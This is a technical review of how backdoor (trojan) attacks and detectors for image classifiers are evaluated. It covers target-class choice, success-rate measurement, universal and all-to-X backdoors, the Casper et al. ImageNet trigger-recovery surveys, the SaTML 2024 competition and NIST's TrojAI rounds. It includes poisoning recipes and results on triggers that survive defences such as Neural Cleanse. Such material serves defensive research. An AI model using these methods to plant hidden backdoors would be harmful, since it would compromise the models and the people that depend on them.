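Papers on defences often use a fixed target class instead of a random one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) uses class 0 for all its models "for simplicity". If a benchmark did the same, a tool that always answered "class 0" would identify every target correctly. With random targets and ten classes, it would be right about 10% of the time.

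A fixed target can also make a quirk of one class look like a property of backdoors. Abad, Franch and colleagues made small changes to CIFAR-10 images that pushed backdoored networks towards any wrong answer. The backdoor's target, class 0 ("plane"), was among the least common answers. They attribute this to the backdoor's region of feature space being far from most images, but perhaps networks without a backdoor also rarely mistake other images for planes. Repeating the test with other targets would help show whether the result depends on the class.

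*L-RED* (2020) has a similar problem. It always pairs its "global" trigger with the target "truck" and its "local" trigger with the target "car", choices the paper calls "arbitrary". A difference in results between the two triggers could therefore also come from the targets.

Random choice avoids these problems but rarely produces similar pairs when there are many classes. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, but a random source and target are both dog breeds only about 1.4% of the time. A builder who wants to know how tools handle backdoors between similar classes has to choose some pairs deliberately.

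### Images that already belong to the target class

The evaluator should exclude the target class's own images from the attack success rate. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) does this for one group of backdoors by testing on the 9,000 images from the other nine classes.

The effect of including these images depends on the number of classes. A model without a backdoor gives exactly one answer for each triggered image, so the shares of images that it assigns to the $K$ classes must add up to 1:

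$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\Pr[\hat y(T(x))=t]=1.$$

Averaged over all possible targets, the model's apparent success rate is therefore $1/K$, however accurate it is. That is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand. If the evaluator excludes the target class's images, only misclassifications count. With classes of equal size and an accuracy of $a$ on the triggered images, the average becomes

$$\frac{1-a}{K-1}.$$

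For a model with 92% accuracy, this is about 0.9% with ten classes and 0.008% with a thousand.

Abad, Franch and colleagues probably included the target class's own images when they tested their clean models on triggered images. Those models assigned about 10% of the triggered images to the target class on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. The researchers describe these rates as close to random chance, which is $1/K$ for 10, 100 and 200 classes. However, the CIFAR-10 models had clean accuracies of 79% and 88%, so without the target class's images their rates should have been only about 1% to 2% on average.

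Whether the test includes the target class's images matters most when a defence seems to have worked. In the same study, a repair method reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 7% and 10%. If the test included those images, a model without a backdoor would also score 10%. If it excluded them, the trigger may still work on almost a tenth of the images. On ImageNet, the choice changes the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. With an all-to-all mapping, no image already belongs to its target class, so there is nothing to exclude.

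*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter rule, which counts an image only if a clean model would assign it to a class other than the target both with and without the trigger. Without this rule, a "trigger" that replaced the whole image with a picture of a deer would make every good classifier look backdoored. The rule also excludes ordinary confusion between classes such as dogs and cats, but the evaluator needs a clean model to apply it.

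### How similarity affects success

The choice of target class made little difference in one test. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), which uses a trigger that imitates a reflection, reports results for five target classes of German traffic signs. The attack's success rate was between 88.0% and 91.8%, and clean accuracy was between 81.3% and 86.3%. Five classes are too few to rule out larger effects elsewhere.

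Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, found larger effects when they chose classes by similarity. Their backdoors have one trigger but $X$ targets, where $X$ can be anything from 2 to the number of classes. They divide the classes into $X$ groups and give each group its own target. The method works like this:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and average its internal features over the images of each class.
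2. Measure the distance between the averages for every pair of classes.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to put similar classes in the same group.
4. Give each group a different target, choosing the targets so that the total distance between classes and their targets is as large as possible.

Similar classes should be easier for the network to treat as one group, and a distant target should interfere less with features of the source. On CIFAR-100, grouping similar classes and assigning each group a distant target raised the success rate by an average of 25.8 percentage points with 10 targets and 17.5 points with 50, compared with random groups and targets.

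When every class has its own target, each group contains only one class, so the clustering has no effect. Any improvement over the usual next-class mapping must come from choosing distant targets. The improvement averaged 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 5.7 on CIFAR-100 and 6.4 on TinyImageNet. This is fairly good evidence that backdoors with distant targets are easier to plant, though the effect is modest. The classifier used to measure the distances didn't need the same architecture as the victim model, so a benchmark builder could measure class similarity with almost any reasonable model.

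Similarity between classes also affects which other classes a one-to-one backdoor works on. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers* reports that, in many networks with a single source class, the trigger also sent many images from other classes to the target. It attributes this "collateral damage" to those classes' resemblance to the source. A backdoor meant for deer might therefore also work on horses, and a detector that named horses as the source would be partly right. Builders who use cover images should probably include plenty from the classes most like the source.

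The effect of adding more source classes depends on the attack. *CASSOCK* (2022) used the first $k$ classes of the traffic sign dataset as sources and found that both the success rate and the misfires on other classes rose with $k$. If it kept the dataset's usual numbering, in which speed limit signs come first, the early additions were very similar to one another. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found that success fell with more source classes. Its poisoned images belong to the target class and show no trigger, but have features like those of triggered source images. The attack worked 69.3% of the time with one chosen source class, but only 30.7% with any class as the source. A small set of poisoned images apparently couldn't represent such varied source images.

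### How similarity might affect detection

It is less clear whether a backdoor between similar classes is harder to detect. Tang and colleagues' 2022 paper approaches the question by measuring how far the backdoored task is from the ordinary one. Their distance $d$ is the largest difference in probability that any test on labelled images could find between the two, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Reese and colleagues give a version of the theory in which, under a mild condition,

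$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)P\;\le\;d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\,P.$$

$P$ is the share of ordinary images on which the trigger should work. $\beta$ describes how common triggered images are in the backdoored task, relative to the originals, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. $\Delta$ measures how differently the clean and backdoored models label triggered images. It is smaller if the clean model already gives the target class a relatively high probability, as it might when the source and target classes are dogs and cats. $\kappa$ is how many times rarer triggered images are than their originals in ordinary data.

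For a patch of random pixels, $\kappa$ is enormous because ordinary photographs practically never contain the patch. The term with $\Delta$ then disappears, the two bounds meet, and the similarity of the classes no longer matters. Similarity could matter for a fork, which does appear in ordinary photographs. This analysis applies to an ideal test, and some class pairs might still be easier than others for a real detector.

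A direct test of whether class similarity affects detection would train otherwise identical models with similar and dissimilar source-target pairs, then compare a detector's scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues came fairly close by applying six defences to backdoors with random and optimised class mappings. The backdoors with optimised mappings kept higher success rates in 58 of 72 comparisons. But they were usually stronger before the defences too, so the result doesn't show that dissimilar targets make backdoors harder to detect or remove.

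### More than one target

The number of targets matters much more than which one the builder picks. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned and mappings that ignored similarity, Wang, Tian and colleagues measured a success rate of 87.8% for one target, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten. With 5% poisoned, all the backdoors were strong, but the number of targets affected how well the defences worked. One defence, which tries to train a clean model on the poisoned data, cut the success rate to 0.7% with one target and 4.6% with two, but left it at 58.9% with five and 85.4% with ten.

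Another defence relies on networks learning the backdoor faster than the ordinary task. That is plausible when the rule is "trigger means deer", but less so when the network must first recognise the source class. Having many targets isn't enough to defeat every defence. A method called IBD kept the attack's success rate below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets when each target had its own trigger, but only with two when the targets shared a trigger.

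In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) planted a backdoor that is "universal" because it can target any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, each with its own trigger. Poisoning hundreds of images for each class would affect over 10% of the dataset, so they designed triggers that make each other easier for the network to learn.

They ran 25 images per class through an existing classifier and compressed each image's features to 30 numbers. For each class, they recorded whether its average for each number was above or below the overall average. This gave a code of 30 ones and zeros, which they drew as a grid of black and white squares covering 3.8% of the image. Classes with similar features have similar codes, so training on an image poisoned for one target also helps the network learn part of the trigger for others. The baseline used an unrelated random pattern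 for each target. The table shows success rates averaged over all 1,000 targets.

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Coded patches | Random patches | Coded blends | Random blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

With two poisoned images per target, the coded patches worked 80% of the time. The random patches worked 0.1% of the time, which is the $1/K$ expected from a model without a backdoor. With eight images per target, the random patches did better than the coded ones, because 30 bits were too few to give every class a distinct code. An average success rate of 95.5% is possible even if the backdoor fails completely for 45 of the 1,000 targets.

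Schneider and colleagues also tested whether poisoning images for some target classes makes the attack more effective on others. They poisoned exactly one image for each of 100 targets and added more poisoned images only for the other 900. Success on the 100 targets rose from almost nothing to over 70%, while the random patches showed no such effect. With 12,000 poisoned images, the method worked 91.8% of the time on 4,000 classes but only 47.3% on 6,000.

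Backdoors like this undermine tests, such as Neural Cleanse, that look for one unusual class. Schneider and colleagues repaired their models with Neural Cleanse, which lowered the success of the coded patches by at most 10 points. That result alone is weak evidence against the single-target assumption, because three other repair methods did little better and the random patches also still worked after repair.

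Li, He and colleagues tested detection more directly, with ten triggers in each model. Four detectors did well on all-to-one backdoors, but their AUROC was nearly 50% lower on all-to-all ones, and none could identify the targets. The patch sizes that Neural Cleanse found varied between classes with no useful pattern.

A detector could instead compare the patch sizes with those from clean models of the same kind, which wouldn't require any class to stand out from the rest. A benchmark that includes many-target models also needs a different way to score answers, because a tool that picks a class at random is always right when all 1,000 classes are targets.

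## The ImageNet benchmark that asks people to find the trigger

The ImageNet benchmark by Casper and colleagues relies on people to find the trigger, whereas most backdoor benchmarks have a computer compare a tool's answer with the planted trigger. This only works if the triggers are easy to recognise, so Casper and colleagues chose objects and textures that most members of the public would know.

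### Twelve backdoors in one network

Two epochs of fine-tuning (two further passes through the training set) planted all 12 backdoors together in a ResNet-50. The arrows point to the target classes.

| Family | Universal | Class-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross | green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose |
| Style | jaguar → vizsla (a hunting dog); elephant skin → ice cream | jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin |
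| Natural feature | fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; donut → spoonbill | none |

Casper and colleagues don't explain the empty cell, but it would have been hard to fill. Each natural feature took about 850 relabelled photographs, and hardly any ImageNet class has that many photographs showing the same unrelated object.

Every trigger appears once, with one target class and one scope. All the triggers share one training run, so the results can't show how much would change if someone planted them again.

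### Saliency maps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods, which produce a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. These methods need an image to explain, so the researchers used 100 images that already contained one of the patches. They checked whether the heat maps highlighted the patch, although in practice someone with such an image could see the patch without a heat map.

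The score was the correlation between the heat map $a$ and a mask $b$ that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

The sums run over all pixels, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are averages. A perfect map scores 1. A map that marked exactly half of the patch and nothing else would score about 0.69. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the network. If a saliency method scores no higher than the edge detector, its maps may reflect the picture more than the network.

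Casper and colleagues ran the test on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19 with the same patches. Of the 16 methods, six beat the edge detector on average. Five of these were among the six methods that change or remove parts of the image and measure the effect on the output, and most of the five won by a modest margin. The other ten methods calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels, and only one of them, called "saliency", beat the edge detector.

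Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. That makes sense for a compact patch, since covering it removes the trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large features and combinations of features. They tested no style or natural-feature triggers in this part.

There is no reason to expect a heat map to highlight a patch that didn't change the network's prediction. *SPADE* (2023), which also tests saliency methods on patch backdoors in an ImageNet ResNet-50, therefore keeps only images that the network classified correctly without the patch and as the target class with it, leaving 21,121 validation images. This stricter rule would probably have changed little for Casper and colleagues, whose patches worked at least 92% of the time.

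### Nine ways to draw a trigger

The main trial tested synthesis methods, which construct a picture of the trigger without needing an example of it. They were told the target class but not the trigger. Seven came from earlier work and two were new:

- TABOR searches for a mask and a pattern, with penalties that favour compact triggers.
- Feature visualisation builds a picture that strongly excites a chosen neuron. Casper and colleagues tested four versions. They visualised either the target class's output neuron or ten inner neurons, and described the picture either as a sum of waves ("Fourier") or with a small network that turns each pixel's position into a colour ("CPPN").
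- Adversarial patch optimises the pixels of a patch so that it sends many images to the target class wherever it lands.
- RFLA-Perturb ("robust feature-level adversaries") makes such a patch with an image generator. It adjusts the generator's internal activity instead of the pixels, so the patch tends to look like a picture of something.
- RFLA-Gen, one of the new methods, retrains the generator itself, which can then produce many different patches.
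- SNAFUE, the other new method, looks for real photographs that affect the network in the same way as the RFLA patches.

To choose the ten inner neurons, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and measured how much the target's output rose. The last layer only adds up weighted activations, so for an image $x$ the rise is

$$w_{ti}\,a_i(x),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ti}$ is the weight that connects it to target $t$. They kept the neurons with the largest average rise over validation images. Ordinary validation images contain no smileys or jaguar textures, however, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger would have an average close to zero and would probably not make the list.

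SNAFUE starts with ten synthetic patches and a library of 265,457 photographs and image fragments. It passes them through the network and compares their activations in the second-to-last layer. From the 300 library images most similar to any synthetic patch, it keeps the ten that, when pasted into other images, push them most strongly towards the target class. It leaves out images that the network already associates with the target, because a picture of a bullfrog would not usefully explain the class "bullfrog". In a separate test, Casper and colleagues added the four planted patches to the library. SNAFUE returned the right patch among its top ten for only two of the four.

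### What people recognised

For each trigger, each method produced 100 pictures, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten with the best loss. SNAFUE's ten were photographs. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100, and nobody took more than one survey. Nine groups each saw the output of one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. Each survey had a question for every trigger, with eight possible answers, plus an easy question to check that people were paying attention. The wrong answers resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. The answers were pictures for patches and styles, and words for natural features.

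The table shows the share of people who chose the right trigger, averaged over the triggers in each cell. Random guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | Universal patches | Class-specific patches | Universal styles | Class-specific styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 14% | 26% | 30% | 24% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 14% | 8% | 22% | 14% | 7% | 12% |
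| Target neuron, Fourier | 16% | 8% | 19% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 48% | 11% | 11% | 9% | 33% | 24% |
| Target neuron, CPPN | 86% | 37% | 11% | 1% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 40% | 56% | 13% | 24% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 78% | 24% | 9% | 16% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 41% | 43% | 24% | 2% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 51% | 7% | 10% | 11% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 72% | 45% | 8% | 7% | 81% | 49% |

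The best single method was RFLA-Perturb, at 47%. The organisers' post *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* explains that the 49% that later became the record to beat came from the group that saw all nine methods. The difference is not statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues conclude that users should have a toolbox of methods instead of relying on one. The results only partly support this. For each patch and natural feature, at least one method let more than two-thirds of people recognise it, and no method did so for all of them. But for each of the 12 triggers, the combined survey did worse than the best single method. With RFLA-Gen alone, 69% of people identified the strawberry and 86% the donut, compared with only 35% and 45% with the combined pictures. People shown a good picture among several bad ones often couldn't tell which to trust.

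Averaged over the nine methods, people recognised 40% of natural features, 33% of patches and 14% of styles. Attack success followed almost the reverse order, with natural features by far the weakest. With RFLA-Perturb, 98% of people recognised the fork, although the fork backdoor worked on only 30.8% of test photographs. So the network had learned to connect forks with cicadas. A synthesis method can draw the fork large and unobstructed, which may activate the target class more strongly than a fork at the edge of a plate. This fits the idea that natural triggers often fail because of how they appear in photographs.

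RFLA's generator, BigGAN, may also have helped, because it was trained on ImageNet. Casper and colleagues chose natural features outside ImageNet's classes, but some are similar to those classes. BigGAN can already draw Granny Smith apples and cheeseburgers, which are ImageNet classes, and this makes it easier to generate the apple and sandwich features.

The green star is supposed to work only on wallets, yet 73% of people recognised it from the CPPN picture of the orangutan neuron, which the method made without any wallet image. Perhaps the star activates that neuron by itself, in which case the backdoor is less class-specific than labelled.

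### CLIP as a judge

Surveys cost money and take time, so Casper and colleagues also gave the questions to CLIP, the model that matches images with text. CLIP turns the tool's picture into a list of numbers $u$ and each option into a list $v_k$. Its confidence in option $k$ is then

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\tau\cos(u,v_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8}e^{\tau\cos(u,v_j)}},$$

where the cosine measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant.

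CLIP's average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the method, while people were right between 12% and 47% of the time. Averaged over the methods, CLIP's confidence was 54% for the sandwich and 39% for the clownfish, but no more than 16% for any other trigger. For the fork it was 3%, while people were right 44% of the time.

Casper and colleagues conclude that human trials remain the best standard. That seems right, but the two scores measure slightly different things. The human score is the share of people who chose an answer, while CLIP's is a confidence that depends heavily on $\tau$. With $\tau=100$, roughly the value in CLIP's released versions, an option whose similarity is 0.03 higher than another's gets 20 times the confidence. The right answer can therefore get a very low score even when it is a close second. Counting how often CLIP ranks the right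 answer first would be a fairer comparison.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on two challenges that the organisers then opened to others, from September 2023 to March 2024. The first offered $4,000 for beating 49% on the 12 known triggers. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions per trigger, and the organisers surveyed 100 people as before. The second offered $1,000 for identifying each of four secret natural-feature triggers in the same network, "by any means necessary".

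MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks four entries in the first challenge. Yun and colleagues came first with RFLA-Gen2, the only entry to set a new record. FEUD, from a team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, was second. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, was third, and Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, was fourth. A fifth entrant, who used SNAFUE, took part only in the second challenge. The table shows how the five did on the secret triggers.

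| Secret trigger | Target class | Attack success rate | Correct guesses (of 5) | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 | none |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 | barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 | white dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 | boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

These results are more impressive than the survey scores because the entrants had no options to choose from. Four of the five entrants found the chair, even though it was the weakest of all 16 backdoors. Some of the wrong guesses seem to describe the target class instead of the trigger. Barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags.

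The main difficulty for several entries was separating the trigger from the target class's ordinary features. Prototype Generation builds an image that produces a high output for the target class, with few constraints on how the image looks. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising this output alone produced the ordinary features and hid the trigger. They changed the objective and rewarded variety among the images, but the problem was still noticeable. They had deliberately kept the constraints weak, because a method that strongly favours realistic pictures can produce something sensible-looking that the network never learned. A survey about what a picture resembles will tend to favour realism, so the ranking may undervalue methods that keep these constraints weak.

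RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs each found all four secret triggers, and both compared the backdoored network with a clean one. Yun and colleagues retrained an image generator to make patches, penalised any resemblance to the target class, and looked at which classes the backdoored network confused more than the clean one did. Two of their guesses, "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", are ImageNet classes, so the names may have come from this comparison.

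TextCAVs doesn't draw anything. As Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain, it tests how sensitive a class is to a word. CLIP turns the word $c$ into a list of numbers $\Psi(c)$, and a trained linear layer $h$ translates these into the activations of the network under inspection. If $w_t$ holds the last layer's weights for class $t$, the sensitivity is

$$S_{c,t}=w_t\cdot h(\Psi(c)).$$

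After $h$ has been trained, this takes no images at all, so a user can test a new word almost instantly. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the top words for "bullfrog" were other frogs, toads and turtles, which would bury a trigger such as "smiley". For the competition, Nicolson therefore ranked words by how much more sensitive the backdoored network was than a clean ResNet-50:

$$S_{c,t}^{\text{backdoored}}-S_{c,t}^{\text{clean}}.$$

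The ordinary features largely cancel out. The words came from a language model, which listed things related to each ImageNet class.

A clean copy of the network makes the task much easier, but a user who had one could often use it instead of the suspect network. Someone looking for a flaw that the network learned from its original training data has no clean copy to compare it with. Nicolson and colleagues later tested TextCAVs without subtracting a clean model's scores. They trained a chest X-ray classifier on data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a medical device, such as a tube. Of the 50 sentences to which the "collapsed lung" class was most sensitive, 44 mentioned such devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data.

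### Why nobody recovered the styles

The competition entries also failed on styles. In Reese and colleagues' per-trigger results for FEUD, people recognised an average of 59% of its patches, 63% of its natural features and 13% of its styles. The overall average was 45%, slightly below RFLA-Perturb's.

Casper, Yun and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to bring out a style in a form that people can interpret, or that the styles themselves may be too hard for survey participants to recognise.

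Good evidence supports the first explanation. Adversarial patch, both RFLA methods and SNAFUE produce small patches, and FEUD's published code makes a 64×64 patch by default. A patch can show some jaguar fur, but the backdoor responds to a whole photograph redrawn with jaguar spots. It may then be easier for the search to produce something from the target class. FEUD also describes the recovered trigger in words, and Moore and Shriver list the descriptions. For the jaguar style, whose target is a breed of dog, the description is of a dog standing in grass. For elephant skin, whose target is ice cream, it is of a plate of food. FEUD penalises resemblance to the target class, but the penalty doesn't seem to have been enough to prevent this.

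But the patch format can't be the whole explanation, because TABOR and the feature visualisation methods could change the entire image and didn't recover the styles either. TABOR's style scores look better than chance, with 45% for jellybeans, but Casper and colleagues attribute this to coincidence. Its images were essentially noise, which may have looked more like jellybeans than like the other options.

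The second explanation is easy to test. The organisers could show people ten photographs redrawn in the jellybean style and ask the same question with the same eight options. If most people chose jellybeans, the low scores would be due to the tools; otherwise, no tool could be expected to score well. Casper and colleagues report no such control for any family. Without one, a low style score could mean either that the tool is poor or that people can't answer the question.

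### What two triggers per cell can show

Casper and colleagues state that the standard error of each score is at most 5 percentage points. This follows from the formula for a share $p$ among 100 people,

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}\le 0.05.$$

The margin of error describes how much a score might change if 100 other people answered the same question about the same pictures. It doesn't cover how the score might change with a different trigger, target class or set of wrong answers. TABOR's 45% for jellybeans is far too high to come from 100 people guessing independently, but it probably doesn't show that the pictures revealed the trigger, because all 100 people saw the same misleading noise.

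In 26 of the 108 combinations of a single method and a trigger, at most 5% of people chose the right answer. Random guessing would have produced about one such result. The pictures must often have steered people towards a particular wrong answer, so the 12.5% expected from random guessing is a poor guide to what a useless picture would score on any one question.

Triggers in the same cell can also get very different scores. With RFLA-Gen, all 100 people recognised the sandwich and only one recognised the fork, although both are universal natural features. Let $r_j$ be the score of trigger $j$ in a cell with true average $\mu$. Then

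$$r_j=\mu+u_j+e_j,$$

where $u_j$ is everything particular to that trigger and its question, and $e_j$ is the luck of which people took the survey. If these have variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average of two triggers has a variance of about $(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2)/2$. Surveying more people reduces only $\sigma_e^2$, which is already small. To reduce the rest, the builder needs more triggers.

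The next table applies this to the combined survey. The intervals treat the triggers in each cell as a random sample of similar triggers, which is a generous assumption because the researchers picked them by hand.

| Comparison | Number of triggers | Difference in recognition (points) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches minus styles | 4 and 4 | 51 | 36 to 66 |
| Universal minus class-specific patches | 2 and 2 | 27 | −17 to 70 |
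| Universal minus class-specific styles | 2 and 2 | 1 | −16 to 18 |
| Natural features minus universal patches | 4 and 2 | 9 | −41 to 59 |

Only the difference between patches and styles is clear. All four styles scored below each of the other eight triggers. If trigger family made no difference, a random ordering of the 12 triggers would have a 1 in 495 chance of producing this result.

The effect of scope remains unknown. Universal patches did better than class-specific ones by 27 points, with an interval of about 17 to 36 points if survey participants were the only source of uncertainty. But the comparison uses only two patches of each kind, a smiley and a clownfish against a star and a strawberry, and three of the nine methods did better on the class-specific pair. The style triggers can't show an effect of scope because people never recognised them, and the natural features all have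 the same scope.

In the combined survey, recognition rates averaged 60% for the eight universal triggers and 26% for the four class-specific ones. This 34-point gap is misleading because four of the universal triggers are natural features, which people recognised most easily. Without those four, the gap is 14 points.

The natural features also had twice the poisoning rate of the patches, and people matched them to words instead of pictures. Even with many more triggers, the survey couldn't have separated the effects of these differences from the effect of trigger family.

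A benchmark designed to measure the effect of scope would need more patches. If scores within a cell typically vary by 25 points, roughly the spread of the natural features in the combined survey, estimating the difference between scopes to within 20 points would take about a dozen patches of each scope. Testing the same patches in both scopes would probably require fewer. The builder could make the green star universal in one network and specific to wallets in another, do the reverse with the smiley, and keep each trigger's target class and wrong answers the same. Comparing each trigger with itself would mostly cancel out differences in how easy the patches are to recognise.

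## The TrojAI collections, where trigger and scope are experimental factors

The ImageNet benchmark put 12 triggers into one network, while TrojAI trained thousands of networks with at most four triggers each. With so many models, the effect of a choice such as trigger type or scope can stand out from the quirks of a single trigger or training run. TrojAI held five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers. The model counts listed by Reese and colleagues for these rounds total 6,479, and about half of the models are backdoored.

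### Factors, levels and hidden test sets

NIST set up the rounds as planned experiments. It chose a few properties as factors, set the levels each could take, and trained models at the various combinations. In Round 1, for example, trigger size had two levels, each with random variation of up to four percentage points. NIST let other properties, such as the trigger's colour, vary freely and recorded their values.

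| Round | Training / test / holdout models | What NIST varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | Architecture, trigger size, share of the target class poisoned |
| 2 | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | Number of classes, polygon or filter, one, two or all source classes |
| 3 | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | The same as Round 2, plus the type and strength of adversarial training |
| 4 | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | Up to two triggers per model, with conditions on when they fire |
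| 11 (September 2022) | 288 / 216 / 216 | None, one, two or four triggers, more conditions, up to about 130 classes |

Research teams got the training models with the answers. They submitted their detectors as programs, which NIST ran on the hidden test models without an internet connection. Reese and colleagues explain that giving teams the test models would have let them study the models by hand, but the aim was to develop automatic tools. Teams could submit about twice a day and might gradually have learned about the test set from their scores, so NIST kept the holdout set as a check.

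In the early rounds, the main score was cross-entropy. If a detector reports a probability $p$ that a model has a backdoor, its penalty is

$$-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. To "beat" a round, a team had to average below half of that, 0.345, which is what a detector would score if it gave the right answer a probability of 71% every time.

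Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In Round 2, a detector from Indiana University had an AUROC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times the score for always answering 50%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, and TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure.

### Round 1 and its mislabelled models

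Each Round 1 classifier distinguished five imaginary traffic signs. Three architectures, two trigger sizes and two poisoned shares gave 12 combinations. NIST found no clear pattern for trigger size or poisoned share in plots of the detectors' cross-entropy, and the same plots show no clear difference between architectures.

These plots could easily have missed a moderate effect. NIST doesn't specify which models it plotted, but the test set had only about 50 backdoored models, or roughly four per combination. Plotting one factor at a time also can't reveal combined effects. For example, small triggers might be hard to find only when the builder has poisoned few images.

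NIST's page for the round lists six "poisoned" models without a trigger, but its earlier notice to participants listed only four, two in the training set and two in the test set. The notice's four identification numbers are the same ones the page lists under training data, but one of them, 1088, seems too high for a training set of 1,000 models. NIST may have renumbered the two test models later and listed them twice.

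Two wrong labels matter more in the test set than in the training set. If NIST left these models in the scoring, even a perfect detector would have had an AUROC of only about 0.98, because it couldn't distinguish 2 of the 50 models labeled as backdoored from clean ones. If the detector assigned each of those two a 1% probability of having a backdoor, they would have added 0.09 to its average cross-entropy, about a quarter of the maximum allowed for beating the round.

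### Scope, filters and adversarial training

Round 2 is the most direct test of these choices so far, because NIST made both trigger type and scope controlled factors. The number of classes ranged from 5 to 25. The models used more than 20 architectures, up from three in Round 1, but architecture was no longer a controlled factor.

Round 2 crossed two levels for the number of classes with two trigger types and three scopes, which again gave 12 combinations. The test set had 72 backdoored models, or six per combination.

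Kulp-McDowall (2020) told participants in *Round 3 is Now Live!* that TrojAI moved on to Round 3 partly because of concerns about false positives in the Round 2 data. Networks without a backdoor often have weak spots where a small change to the image changes the predicted class. A detector that searches for triggers can mistake these for planted triggers.

Adversarial training makes such weak spots rarer. For some batches of images, the program first looks for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the loss, and then trains the network to give the right answer anyway:

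$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* gives limits of 4, 8 or 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and 10% or 30% of batches were treated this way. One method searched for the change in 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Each step was $2\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so the search could just cross the allowed range from one end to the other. The second, faster method used a step size of $1.2\varepsilon$.

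The settings give 24 versions of the first method and 6 of the second. Crossing these 30 versions with the 12 combinations from Round 2 gives 360 possible configurations, but the test set had only 144 backdoored models. That is enough to estimate the average effect of a factor, but hardly enough to estimate how the factors interact.

### Several triggers in one model

The announcement of Round 4 promised subtler triggers, and models could now have two at once.

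The next six rounds covered language models and object detectors. TrojAI returned to image classification in September 2022 to measure progress since Round 4 (Majurski, 2022, *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard*). NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* describes models with up to four triggers, each built on one of three architectures, including a vision transformer. Conditional triggers could now require a particular texture as well as a place or colour. Two polygons with the same shape and colour could lead to different target classes, depending on where they were on the sign.

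NIST also added many more non-working triggers and put some of them in the training images of clean models. If only backdoored models had seen polygons during training, a detector could identify them by looking for signs that a network had learned to recognise polygons, without checking whether polygons changed the network's output.

Detectors also could not search every pair of source and target classes within the time limits. In Round 3, they had 36 hours for 288 models, or 7.5 minutes each. A model with 25 classes has 600 ordered pairs, which leaves 0.75 seconds per pair. In September 2022 the limit was 15 minutes per model, but a model with 130 classes has 16,770 pairs, which leaves about 0.05 seconds per pair.

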